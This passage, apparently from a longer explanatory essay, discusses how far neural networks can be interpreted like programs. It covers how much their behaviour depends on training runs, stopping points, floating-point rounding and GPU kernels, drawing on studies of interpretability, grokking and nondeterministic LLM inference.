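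The model uses 9,972 pieces, but a typical token needs only 205 of them. Many have a recognisable role; for example, two work together to detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". The researchers also rewrote by hand a part of the model that helps predict emotions, and the change had the effect they intended. This is the closest thing yet to editing a line of a program.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the pieces explain by finding the point in the original model's training at which it performed as well as the broken-up version. With all the pieces switched on, that point was 82% of the way through training. With only the pieces that the second network selected as necessary, it was between 8% and 12%. These lower figures overstate the shortfall, because a model improves quickly at first and slowly later. The difference in loss means that the reduced version gives the correct next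 token a probability about 21% to 27% lower than the original does, though that difference accounts for much of what separates a good language model from a mediocre one.

The explanation also omits the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back, which hold about 39 million of the 67 million weights. Any combination of the supposedly unnecessary pieces should be safe to remove, but a longer search found combinations whose removal destroyed the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues say that perfect resistance to such a search may not be desirable, but these failures suggest that some of the pieces matter more than the second network estimated.

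### A network with 432 weights

Large networks might be hard to explain only because they are large. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, tested this with networks small enough to print on a page. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The ones ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest.

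ARC's strict standard for explaining a network is that the explanation must let someone work out from the weights how often the network is right, without simply running it on examples. This is possible for a network with 10 weights and lists of two numbers. The network decides by comparing two multiples of the inputs, and in the cases that matter the multipliers differ by about one part in 2,048. ARC used this difference and a little geometry to calculate that the network should be wrong on about one in 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured rate. ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 weights too.

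The next network has 16 hidden units and 432 weights. It takes lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that several units track the largest number so far, and that some of these skip one position. This is sensible because if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest, and the new maximum is the second largest. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden units that is right 99% of the time.

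Even so, ARC does not consider the trained network understood. Its account covers 5 of the 16 hidden units, and most of the others have too many connections to analyse in the same way. ARC's standard is stricter than Lillicrap and Kording's. They would have been satisfied with a description good enough to build an equally powerful network without training, and ARC has already built a better one.

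This result should be compared with programs carefully, because ARC's standard is much higher than the seven-point test that the reverse engineers took. Nobody could calculate how often the written spam filter makes mistakes from its 40 rules alone, since this depends on the mail. But the network also falls short of a lower standard, because ARC can't say what 11 of the 16 hidden units do, whereas a person who decompiled the written filter could say what each rule does.

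### The same answers by different steps

The two password filters from the section on builders' knowledge show in miniature why investigators can disagree about a network's algorithm. Without the final scaling, the counting network and the comparing network compute these functions:

f(a, b) = max(0, a + b) − 2·max(0, a + b − 1)

g(a, b) = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

Here a and b are the earlier inputs x_1 and x_2, for "password" and "ticket". Researchers call the operation max(0, …) a ReLU. Both functions compute what logicians call "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1:

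| a | b | max(0, a + b) | max(0, a + b − 1) | f | max(0, a − b) | max(0, b − a) | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two conventional programs can differ in the same way. One might contain `return a + b == 1` and the other `return a != b`. When each input is 0 or 1, the programs always return the same answer, but the source code shows that one adds the inputs and the other compares them. The difference usually survives in a stripped binary, where one file has an instruction that adds the inputs and the other doesn't. But if a compiler can prove that the inputs are always 0 or 1, it may replace one method with the other, and then the binary shows the steps the processor takes, not the ones the programmer wrote.

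A network can also do both at once. For any number w between 0 and 1, the blend

(1 − w)·f(a, b) + w·g(a, b)

needs four hidden units and gives the right answer in all four cases. If w is 0.3, the network is 70% a counter and 30% a comparer. This affects how it treats the earlier email that contains "password" twice and never mentions a ticket. With word counts as inputs, f is 0 and g is 2, so the blend is 2w. The filters treat a result above ½ as spam, so the network catches this email only if w is greater than ¼. A programmer would hardly write code that solves a problem in two ways and mixes the answers. Training has no reason to avoid such mixtures, as long as they give the right answers on the training data.

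An engineer could find w by reading the weights of a network with four hidden units. In a network with thousands, nobody would know in advance that the algorithms to look for were a counter and a comparer, or which units belonged to each.

Researchers have found that real networks can solve the same problem in different ways. One example is addition on a clock face, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. According to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, a 2022 study found that small networks had learned to represent the numbers as angles and add them, as a clock does. Later work found a variety of other solutions.

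### How many explanations fit one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations a very small network allows. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive or. The network was small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave only right answers with the rest of the network removed.

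The researchers then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. A gate is a simple operation such as AND, which gives 1 if both inputs are 1, or OR, which gives 1 if at least one is. They accepted an interpretation if every unit's activity was consistent with the gate assigned to it. Each circuit had 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

The table above shows how such numbers can arise. The unit max(0, a + b) takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. It can be described as an OR gate if every value above ½ counts as "on", or as an AND gate if only values above 1½ do. Both descriptions fit the unit's activity, and if several units allow two descriptions each, the number of possible combinations doubles with each unit.

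Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for exclusive or and looking for places in the network that might carry them out. To test each place, they gave its units the values they would have had for a different input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. This test is stricter because it intervenes in the computation. Both algorithms passed it perfectly, in 159 different arrangements. They also tried networks of different sizes and other logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

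Part of this abundance comes from describing units only as logic gates. The unit max(0, a + b) adds its inputs, so it is neither an OR gate nor an AND gate. An investigator who could describe it as addition would need one description where Méloux and colleagues found two. Real networks may also allow fewer explanations than a network with a single trivial task. When the researchers trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to about four gates. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but say that someone would have to show why the problem disappears. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. Choosing the simplest explanation did not single one out, because many were equally simple or nearly so.

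Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss one reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. It may be enough that it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Reverse engineers generally work to this standard. Someone repairing a stripped program checks whether the repair works, not whether another description would have fitted equally well. The account of the bracket circuit also meets this standard, since it correctly predicted a mistake nobody had been looking for.

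How much this reply helps depends on which inputs the predictions have to cover. An engineer who cares only about ordinary mail can use either the counting or the comparing explanation, since both are equally good there. But for spammers who repeat a word to get past the filter, the two explanations lead to opposite predictions, and one of them is wrong. The engineer could find out which by testing the filter on such an email, but would have to think of that email before a spammer does.

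## How the result depends on the training run and where it was stopped

Suppose the engineer accidentally deletes the trained spam filter's weights but still has the training program and the 10,000 labelled emails. Running the program again will produce another spam filter, probably about as accurate as the old one, but the two may disagree about some emails. This possibility leads to an argument about what people know when they know how a network was designed:

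1. What a deployed network does depends on the moment at which training stopped, and on the software versions, numerical libraries and hardware that trained the network and now run it.
2. The network's design, meaning its architecture, training procedure and training data, fixes none of these.
3. Therefore, someone who knows the design does not yet know what the deployed network does.

The argument challenges Guest and colleagues' view that people understand networks because they designed them. Its implications for conventional software are less clear. Some readers will conclude that networks are special, because a conventional program's source code determines what it does wherever it runs. Others will conclude that networks are ordinary software, because what a conventional program does also depends on compilers, libraries and hardware. The alarm fault in the 2003 blackout, for example,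 depended on timing.

Neural networks look most unlike other software during training. Training a network twice with the same setup may produce two different algorithms, whereas compiling the same source code twice produces programms with the same algorithm. A training run is more like giving a programmer a specification. Two programmers would write different programs from it, and nobody could tell from the specification which program a company was using.

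The strength of the argument depends on how much the results differ. Networks from two runs might give different answers for one email in a million or one in ten. An engineer could also try to make the second premise false by specifying the stopping point, the random seed and every library version in the design.

### Choosing when to stop

A network that trains for too long may start to fit details specific to its training data, such as the name of one spammer, and get worse at classifying new mail. Engineers guard against this with a method called early stopping. The spam engineer sets aside 2,000 of the 10,000 emails as a validation set and trains on the other 8,000. One pass through those, called an epoch, takes 250 steps of 32 emails. After each epoch, the training program saves a checkpoint and measures the loss on the validation set. If the loss has not improved for a set number of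 epochs, called the patience, the program stops, and the engineer keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

The choice of patience can change which filter the company gets. Suppose the loss reaches a low after epoch 12, doesn't improve for five epochs, and then reaches a new low after epoch 18. An engineer who sets the patience to 3 will deploy the weights from epoch 12, and one who sets it to 10 will deploy those from epoch 18 or later.

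The engineer could also keep the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, which may not be the one with the lowest validation loss. The filter can get more emails right while its loss rises, if it becomes very confident about a few wrong answers. A spam message that the filter gives a 0.01 probability of being spam adds 4.6 to the total loss, about as much as 44 spam messages given a probability of 0.9.

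Pham, Qian and colleagues, in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), found that 77.5% of the researchers and practitioners they surveyed used one of these two criteria. They also trained an image classifier 16 times with the same seeds, software and type of processor. The time each run took to reach its checkpoint with the best validation accuracy ranged from 50 minutes to just over two hours. So writing the stopping rule into the design does not fix the point at which training stops.

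### Grokking

Two checkpoints from late in a run often behave almost identically. The clearest exception is grokking, in which a network learns its training examples quickly but handles new ones only much later.

Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI, who named the effect in 2022, trained small networks on clock-face arithmetic. In their best-known example, division on a clock with 97 hours, the network got nearly all its training questions right within about 1,000 steps, but it took close to a million steps to do as well on questions it had not seen.

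If an engineer stopped this run after 1,000 steps, the network would be close to a lookup table, whereas after a million steps it would have a general method. Both networks have the same design, seed and data, and give the same answers to the training questions. Validation accuracy hardly improved for so long that a patience rule would have ended the run long before the network began to generalise.

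In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the general method in a network that had learned to add on a 113-hour clock. It was the method of adding angles, which this network carries out with rules from school trigonometry, such as

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

where a and b are now the angles for the two numbers. They found that the network builds this method gradually, during a period in which its answers to new questions are still poor, and afterwards clears away the memorised answers. A checkpoint from the middle of the run therefore contains parts of both algorithms, rather like the blend of the counting and comparing filters. A common explanation for the eventual switch is that the training procedure also penalises large weights, and the general method can manage with smaller ones.

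Grokking is good evidence that the design and the data don't determine the algorithm a network learns. But researchers have mostly studied it in small networks with artificial tasks, and the training of a chatbot may have no comparable turning point. The two checkpoints are also easy to tell apart by testing them on a few new questions.

### Seeds, data order and rounding

Fixing the random seed gives every run the same starting weights, data order, and random flipping or cropping of images, but the rounding can still differ between runs.

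Computers do most of a network's calculations in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. A machine that keeps three digits, for example, can get either 100 or 101 when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. Most networks train on graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out thousands of operations at once and may add the results in whatever order they arrive. That order can vary from run to run.

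Warden (2022), in *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks*, says he learned from the numerical experts behind the machine-learning library TensorFlow that every calculation can change the end result, so "every step is a potential weak link". He adds that random seeds are fairly easy to set to a fixed value, though they can be hard to find in a large body of code.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured how much each source of randomness matters. They trained 14-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. For each source, they trained a group of 100 networks, varying only that source. The networks were right about 90% of the time. Summers and Dinneen then counted how often two networks from the same group gave different answers to the same test picture. In one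 group, the only variation came from cuDNN, a library of fast routines for Nvidia's processors.

| What varied between runs | Pictures on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | 10.7% |
| Order of the training pictures | 10.6% |
| Random flips and crops | 10.7% |
| Rounding and order of operations in cuDNN | 10.5% |
| All of these | 10.7% |
| One starting weight, by the smallest possible amount | 10.6% |

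The last row is the most surprising. Summers and Dinneen chose one weight at random and changed its last binary digit, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of networks trained with and without such a change, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch and by more than 10 points after the third. By the end of training, both networks were about 90% accurate, but their weights were different. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of pictures can disagree on at most 20%, so a disagreement of 10.6% is large.

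The effect was similar in a small language model and a classifier of ImageNet photographs. It was weaker in classifiers of handwritten digits, which were over 99% accurate. A one-bit change made two of them disagree on 0.3% of images.

### Why a tiny difference grows

The formula for a training step helps to explain how one digit can affect everything. If w_i is one weight and ε is a small number that sets the size of the steps, then

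new w_i = old w_i − ε · g_i(all current weights, current batch)

where g_i is how fast the loss would rise if w_i rose. Since g_i depends on all the current weights, a difference in one weight at this step can lead to small differences in most of the others at the next. A hidden unit whose sum is almost exactly zero may also be on in one copy of the network and off in the other.

Like the double pendulum, a much simpler formula is sensitive to small changes and still easy to understand. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and replaces it with 4·x·(1 − x), over and over. After ten rounds, starting from 0.51 gives about 0.530, and starting from 0.52 gives about 0.996.

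Linear models do not have this problem. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a model without hidden units, no test answers changed. Adding one layer of hidden units was enough to make training unstable. A linear spam filter should therefore come out the same each time it is trained, while the 4,017-weight filter, which has a hidden layer, may not.

### Tools and hardware

Pham and colleagues tested whether engineers can get the same network twice by holding constant everything they would normally think to control. They trained a large image classifier 16 times on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with the same seeds, library versions and GPU model. Accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%.

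Three things can make repeated training runs give different results. Parallel processes can deliver the training data in a different order. The software tries several routines for each operation at the start of a run and keeps whichever happens to be fastest. And the processor may add rounded numbers in a different order. So the second premise of the argument holds even if the design lists a seed and the version number of every library.

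Accuracy on single classes varied far more. The 16 networks recognised between 38.1% and 90.5% of the camels. The test set had only 21 camels, so the range is from 8 to 19 pictures, and camels were the most extreme class Pham and colleagues found. Of the 901 people who answered their survey, 83.8% did not know, or were not sure, that software and hardware could make runs with identical seeds differ.

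Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), compared several kinds of processor. On ImageNet, two networks that differed only because of their training tools disagreed on 14.68% of the test images, and two that differed only because of their random seeds disagreed on 14.89%. Average accuracy was 76.6% in both cases.

Zhuang and colleagues also tried Google's TPUs, processors that carry out operations in a fixed order. With fixed seeds, repeated runs on a TPU all reached the same accuracy. But changing the order of the data could still change the result through rounding. In one experiment, they put all 50,000 training pictures into a single batch, so that each step added up the contributions of every picture. The order of the pictures makes no mathematical difference to that sum, but the trained networks still made different predictions.

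Engineers can force a GPU to work in a fixed order too, but it then runs more slowly. Zhuang and colleagues tested ten widely used networks and found that computing time increased by between 1% and slightly more than 100%. An unfavourable test network on an older GPU took more than seven times as long. Runs therefore vary partly because engineers choose speed. A fixed order makes a run repeatable, but changing one digit will still produce a different network.

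These experiments used tools that are now several years old, mostly on image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. The percentages are out of date, but training networks still involves rounding and parallel addition.

### When in training a small change matters

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all other randomness to test when in training a small change to a network has the most effect. They trained a network up to some point, copied it, altered the copy slightly, and trained both to the end with the same data in the same order.

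Kwok and colleagues mixed the two networks' weights to judge whether the networks had settled on different solutions. Suppose both networks end with a loss of 0.1. If a network with weights halfway between theirs also has a loss of about 0.1, they have probably found the same solution. If its loss is 1.5, the researchers call the extra 1.4 a barrier between the two networks.

Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. Changes of the same size had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth of the scale of the starting weights to have any effect.

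A barrier might mean only that the two networks have the same hidden units in a different order, just as the spam filter's eight units can be arranged in 40,320 ways. Kwok and colleagues looked for a reordering that would match the units of one network to those of the other, but the barriers did not shrink. They conclude that the networks compute different things, though they can't rule out that a better search would find a match.

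Summers and Dinneen had reported that the beginning of training is not especially sensitive. When they trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let training vary, the final accuracies varied almost as much as when training varied from the start. This is compatible with the result from Kwok and colleagues, who made one change and then kept everything the same, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue to the end. The two studies also used different measures, and two networks with no barrier between them can still disagree about individual pictures.

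Engineers make many deployed networks by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network a little more for a new task. Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning was generally far more stable than training from scratch. But for some language tasks, the networks that had trained longest beforehand were the least stable. Kwok and colleagues describe the training dynamics of language models with billions of weights as "severely understudied". One likely reason is that few people can afford to train such a model twice.

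### Different answers, similar averages

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that training runs hardly differ in the overall quality of the networks they produce, even if two runs disagree on a tenth of all pictures. He trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times for 64 epochs, with a different seed each time. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the 10,000 test pictures. He then split the test pictures into two halves and picked out the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points, so their lead on the first half was mostly luck with those particular pictures.

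Jordan explains this by showing that the networks' errors are nearly independent. One test picture was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the two results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 22.0%, of the networks would get both right. The actual figure was 21.8%.

Independent errors alone would make accuracy on the test set vary from run to run, just as the number of heads varies when people toss 10,000 coins. Only variation beyond that amount indicates that some networks are really better. Jordan measures variation by the standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, and the calculation is approximately

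(true variation)² = (variation on the test set)² − (variation expected from independent errors)²

For runs of 64 epochs this gives √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 percentage points. For runs of only 4 epochs it gives √(0.56² − 0.22²), or about 0.5 points. Longer training therefore made the networks much more alike in quality. (Each was a complete run planned for its length, which is not quite the same as stopping a long run early.)

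The pictures on which networks disagree also tend to be hard to classify, and much of the disagreement is like that between people who have to guess. Jordan describes an earlier finding that if 30% to 40% of networks call each picture in a set a cat, then roughly 30% to 40% of those pictures are cats.

The dependence argument is seriously limited, because someone who knows the design and has seen the results of a few runs can predict the average accuracy of the next one very well. But they can't predict how the resulting network will classify a particular borderline email, which is what matters to the person who sent it.

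Accuracy can also vary more between runs for some groups than it does overall. Zhuang and colleagues trained networks on photographs of celebrities and found that accuracy for older people varied up to 3.3 times as much between runs as overall accuracy did. The training data had few positive examples of older people.

Jordan found two exceptions of his own. Fine-tuning a large version of the language model BERT produced a true variation of about 2 percentage points, ten times as much as for a smaller version. Variation was also larger on test data unlike the training data. ImageNet classifiers varied by 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but by 0.257 on sketches, enough that 50 runs would typically include two that differ by more than a point on sketches. Jordan does not know why. The networks may use different algorithms that agree on familiar inputs, as the counting and comparing filters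 do until a word occurs twice.

### Whether some of the opacity is permanent

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that some opacity may be irreducible because of how networks learn. They focus on what they call learning opacity, a lack of understanding of how the weights develop during training. Researchers can record every weight at every step and still be surprised by effects such as grokking. Stein and Raidl base their case on features that training shares with complex systems in nature, such as populations of predators and prey.

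The result of training depends on the network's starting weights. In one experiment, changing the range from which a program drew its random starting weights changed the test error by up to 12%. In another, such a change decided whether training worked at all. Training also involves feedback, since every weight affects how all the others change. Researchers have no manageable formula for the path the weights take in a realistic network, so they have to run experiments and generalise from them. The result also depends on the training data and their order. In a 2017 experiment, an imperceptible change to one training image reversed the network's answers to 16 of 30 test images.

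Stein and Raidl argue that engineers can't remove these features without fundamentally changing how networks learn. They conclude that trying to reduce opacity "might be a pipe dream" unless engineers build interpretable systems from the start.

Experiments by Kwok and colleagues partly support them. Wider and shallower networks were less sensitive to small changes, as were networks whose training began with smaller steps, but no combination they tried eliminated the sensitivity. Linear models don't have this sensitivity, but they can't solve even the password problem.

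The argument that this sensitivity makes networks permanently opaque is weaker. Sensitivity makes it hard to predict what a run will produce, but researchers may still be able to explain the run afterwards. They are also much better placed than meteorologists, who can't measure the weather exactly or run the same day twice. Stein and Raidl accept that anyone with the training program, settings and data has a complete description of the process. That person can repeat a run with one thing changed and see how the result differs.

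Researchers also understand training better now. Grokking was a surprise in 2022, and within about a year researchers could describe one case of it in detail. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that coarser descriptions, like those scientists use for complex natural systems, might help. If so, the exact path of individual weights may be the main thing that remains opaque, and few people need to know it.

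Even if some learning opacity is permanent, the finished network need not be opaque. Stein and Raidl distinguish the two kinds of opacity, though they expect progress on one to help with the other. A checkpoint is a file whose numbers stay the same however training produced them. The researchers who worked out how a network counts brackets and predicted where it would fail did not need to know which seed had produced it. Similarly, a programmer can read a program without knowing why its author chose one method over another.

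The history of a run matters for other questions, such as why training arrived at this algorithm and whether another run would contain the same circuit. But a company that keeps the checkpoint of its spam filter no longer has to wonder where training stopped. It still has to consider the machine that runs the filter. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme found in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* that the same weights and input can give different results on different platforms.

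## How a fixed network's behaviour depends on software, numerical libraries and hardware

Suppose the company copies the checkpoint of its trained spam filter from an old server to a new one. The weights are identical, yet the same email could reach the inbox on one server and the junk folder on the other. This can happen because the deployed model differs from the theoretical model. The theoretical model is the network as a mathematical function, computed with exact numbers, and it gives each email one value of p. The deployed model is the network as it runs with a particular precision, software and hardware. It rounds after nearly every operation, so its p also depends on the order of the operations, which the weights don't specify.

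### Rounding in 16 bits

Language models commonly run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which keeps eight binary digits, or between two and three decimal ones. From 256 to 512, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 2 apart, so 257 doesn't exist. A processor that adds 1 to 256 has to choose between 256 and 258, which are equally near, and the usual rule for ties picks 256. The order of additions therefore matters:

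(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Real programs rarely lose this much. A kernel is the low-level routine that carries out an operation such as matrix multiplication on a particular processor. It usually keeps its running total in FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. FP32 can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, so both orders give 258. But the kernel often rounds the total back to BF16 when it stores it, which can enlarge a small difference. If one order gives 256.99997 and another gives 257.00003, the stored results are 256 and 258.

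### From a kernel to a different word

A numerical library contains many kernels for multiplying matrices and selects one that should be fast. The selection depends on the processor, the version of the library and the size of the matrices. One kernel might add 4,096 products from first to last. Another might give 1,024 products to each of four parts of the processor and then add the four subtotals. Both methods are correct, but the last digits of their results may differ.

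Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same automatic search for the fastest settings on three Nvidia GPUs. The search chose the same settings on all three GPUs for only three of the nine sizes of matrix multiplication tested. When they repeated the search on a single GPU, the result changed for one of the nine sizes, because two settings were almost equally fast and the timings fluctuated. Rounding inside tensor cores, the specialised GPU circuits that multiply matrices, also differs between generations of Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia has not officially documented it.

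A language model turns the results of all this arithmetic into a score s for each token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_V))

where V is the number of tokens. In greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable next token, with no random sampling. The theoretical model would then produce the same text every time, and many people expect the same of a deployed one.

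Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case where changing the hardware setting changed a model's choice of word. With one setting, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. With another, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead. The ratio of 49.75 to 43.91 is about 1.133, or e^0.125, so the two words' scores differed by 0.125 in the first setting. That is the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32, so a single rounding step probably decided the word.

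After that, the two runs continue different texts, because a language model takes its own earlier words as input. The rest of the two texts can differ completely, even though the arithmetic differed only slightly. The difference may not matter, since an answer that says "that" instead of "the" can be just as correct.

### The effect of other people's requests

A user can get two different answers to the same question even from one server whose hardware and software haven't changed. The usual explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, is that a GPU may add numbers in whatever order they arrive, as in training. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) rejects this explanation for text generation. A short test program that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gets identical bits every time. Some kernels do add numbers in order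 of arrival, including one common in training, but a language model typically uses none of them to generate text.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the same request can get different answers mainly because the batch size changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch to save time, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The library may choose a different kernel for 3 requests than for 30. The server is deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests always gives the same results, but a user can't see the other requests, so the answers seem to vary unpredictably. The effect occurs on GPUs, ordinary processors and Google's TPUs.

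Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3, a language model with 235 billion weights, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. It gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City", both of which are true.

### Twelve settings and three precisions

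Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect test results. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion weights on all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They repeated this in BF16, in FP32, and in FP16, a 16-bit format with three more binary digits of precision than BF16. The table below shows results with greedy decoding for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition problems in mathematics, and MATH500 has 500 problems. "Spread" is the standard deviation across the 12 settings.

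| Precision | AIME'24: spread in accuracy (points) | AIME'24: spread in answer length (tokens) | MATH500: spread in accuracy (points) | MATH500: spread in answer length (tokens) | MATH500 problems where the text differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 | 9,190 | 1.04 | 2,774 | 99.6% |
| FP16 | 5.74 | 5,990 | 1.12 | 2,090 | 86.0% |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 139 | 5.8% |

The 9-point spread is the best-known result, but it amounts to fewer than three of the test's 30 problems. On MATH500, the spread in BF16 is about five of 500 problems. The effect on answer length is more striking, because the model could write at most 32,768 tokens. Yuan and colleagues describe this effect as a difference of up to 9,000 tokens, but that figure is an average standard deviation, so two particular settings can differ by more.

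Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write out long reasoning, varied much less. In BF16, the spread was 1.7 points for its accuracy on AIME'24 and 211 tokens for its answer length. Its text still differed between settings on all 30 problems.

When Yuan and colleagues randomly sampled 64 answers to each AIME'24 problem and averaged the accuracy, the spread across six settings was below 1 point for every model and precision. The hardware therefore seems to affect which problems a model solves on one attempt much more than its average accuracy. Researchers found roughly the same pattern for repeated training runs.

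### How often a small difference changes a word

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, studied output probabilities instead of the text. They ran four models on single GPUs from Nvidia and Huawei, and batched each test question with other, randomly chosen questions. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably with the batch, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed.

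The formula for the spam filter's p largely explains this pattern. If only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by z, the leading token has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A small change δ in z then changes the probability p by about

p · (1 − p) · δ

If δ is 0.06, a probability of 0.5 changes by 0.015, but one of 0.99 changes by only 0.0006.

Fu and colleagues found similar variation in all the models. They infer that noisier arithmetic is probably not the reason one model's text varies more than another's. The more variable model may more often give its top tokens similar probabilities, or it may write longer answers, which have more chances to diverge. If so, an engineer could estimate how unstable a model is from the probabilities in a single run.

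Cooper and colleagues made an estimate of this kind from the margins between the two highest scores at 2.6 million tokens. The median margin, between 4 and 19 depending on the model, was far too large for rounding to matter. But about 1% of tokens had a margin below 0.1, and about 0.01% had one below 0.001. In this range, the share of tokens with a margin below x is roughly 0.1·x.

Changing the GPU shifted the margin by a median of 0.063 in BF16. About 0.63% of tokens therefore had a margin small enough for such a shift to matter. Only half of the shifts favour the other token, so about 0.315% of tokens would change. For an answer of 500 tokens, the chance of at least one change is

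1 − (1 − 0.00315)^500 ≈ 0.79

This simplified calculation uses a single typical shift. Cooper and colleagues used the whole range of shifts, and their predictions were typically 1.5 times the rates they measured.

With FP32 arithmetic, the shift fell to about 0.00003. The same calculation then gives a less than 0.1% chance that a 500-token answer changes. Ten times more precision makes changes about ten times rarer, but only arithmetic that gives identical bits on every machine rules them out.

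### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Running everything in FP32 is simple, but Yuan and colleagues say it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They propose LayerCast, which stores most weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, the text differed between settings on fewer than 3.4% of problems.

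Thinking Machines Lab instead fixed the order of additions so that it didn't depend on the batch size. With its kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the better of two deterministic versions, which the lab had not optimised much. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) soon reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program that many companies use to run language models.

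Repeatable arithmetic also helps with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and a training program rewards the good ones. Usually one piece of software generates the answers and another adjusts the weights. Their kernels round differently, so the model being adjusted differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through when nothing corrected for this mismatch. It went smoothly with a statistical correction, and also without one when both pieces of software produced identical bits.

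Kernels that ignore the batch size can still give different results on different GPUs. Cooper and colleagues wrote a set of kernels called ReproFuse to address this. Instead of tensor cores, the kernels use only the GPU's ordinary multiply-and-add instruction, whose result an international standard fixes to the last bit. They never search for the fastest settings on the local machine. They also divide long sums into segments and add the subtotals in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices.

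They compared three models on four tests, using three generations of Nvidia GPU. In ordinary BF16, the text generated by greedy decoding differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and test. With LayerCast, it differed on at most 0.51%. With ReproFuse, it differed on only one problem across all 12 combinations of model and test. They traced that difference to one token, whose top two candidates had exactly equal scores on one GPU, and then to a kernel in the model's first layer that ReproFuse doesn't replace. The final answer to that problem was still the same.

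ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, and Cooper and colleagues conclude that reproducibility and efficiency do not conflict. That is too optimistic, because LayerCast is slow and ReproFuse does not use the GPU's fastest circuits. They also describe LLM-42, an approach from another group with less overhead, which generates text in the ordinary fast way, regularly checks it against a fixed-order calculation, and goes back if the two differ. Only users who need repeatable answers have to wait for the checks, but the method works only within one type of GPU.

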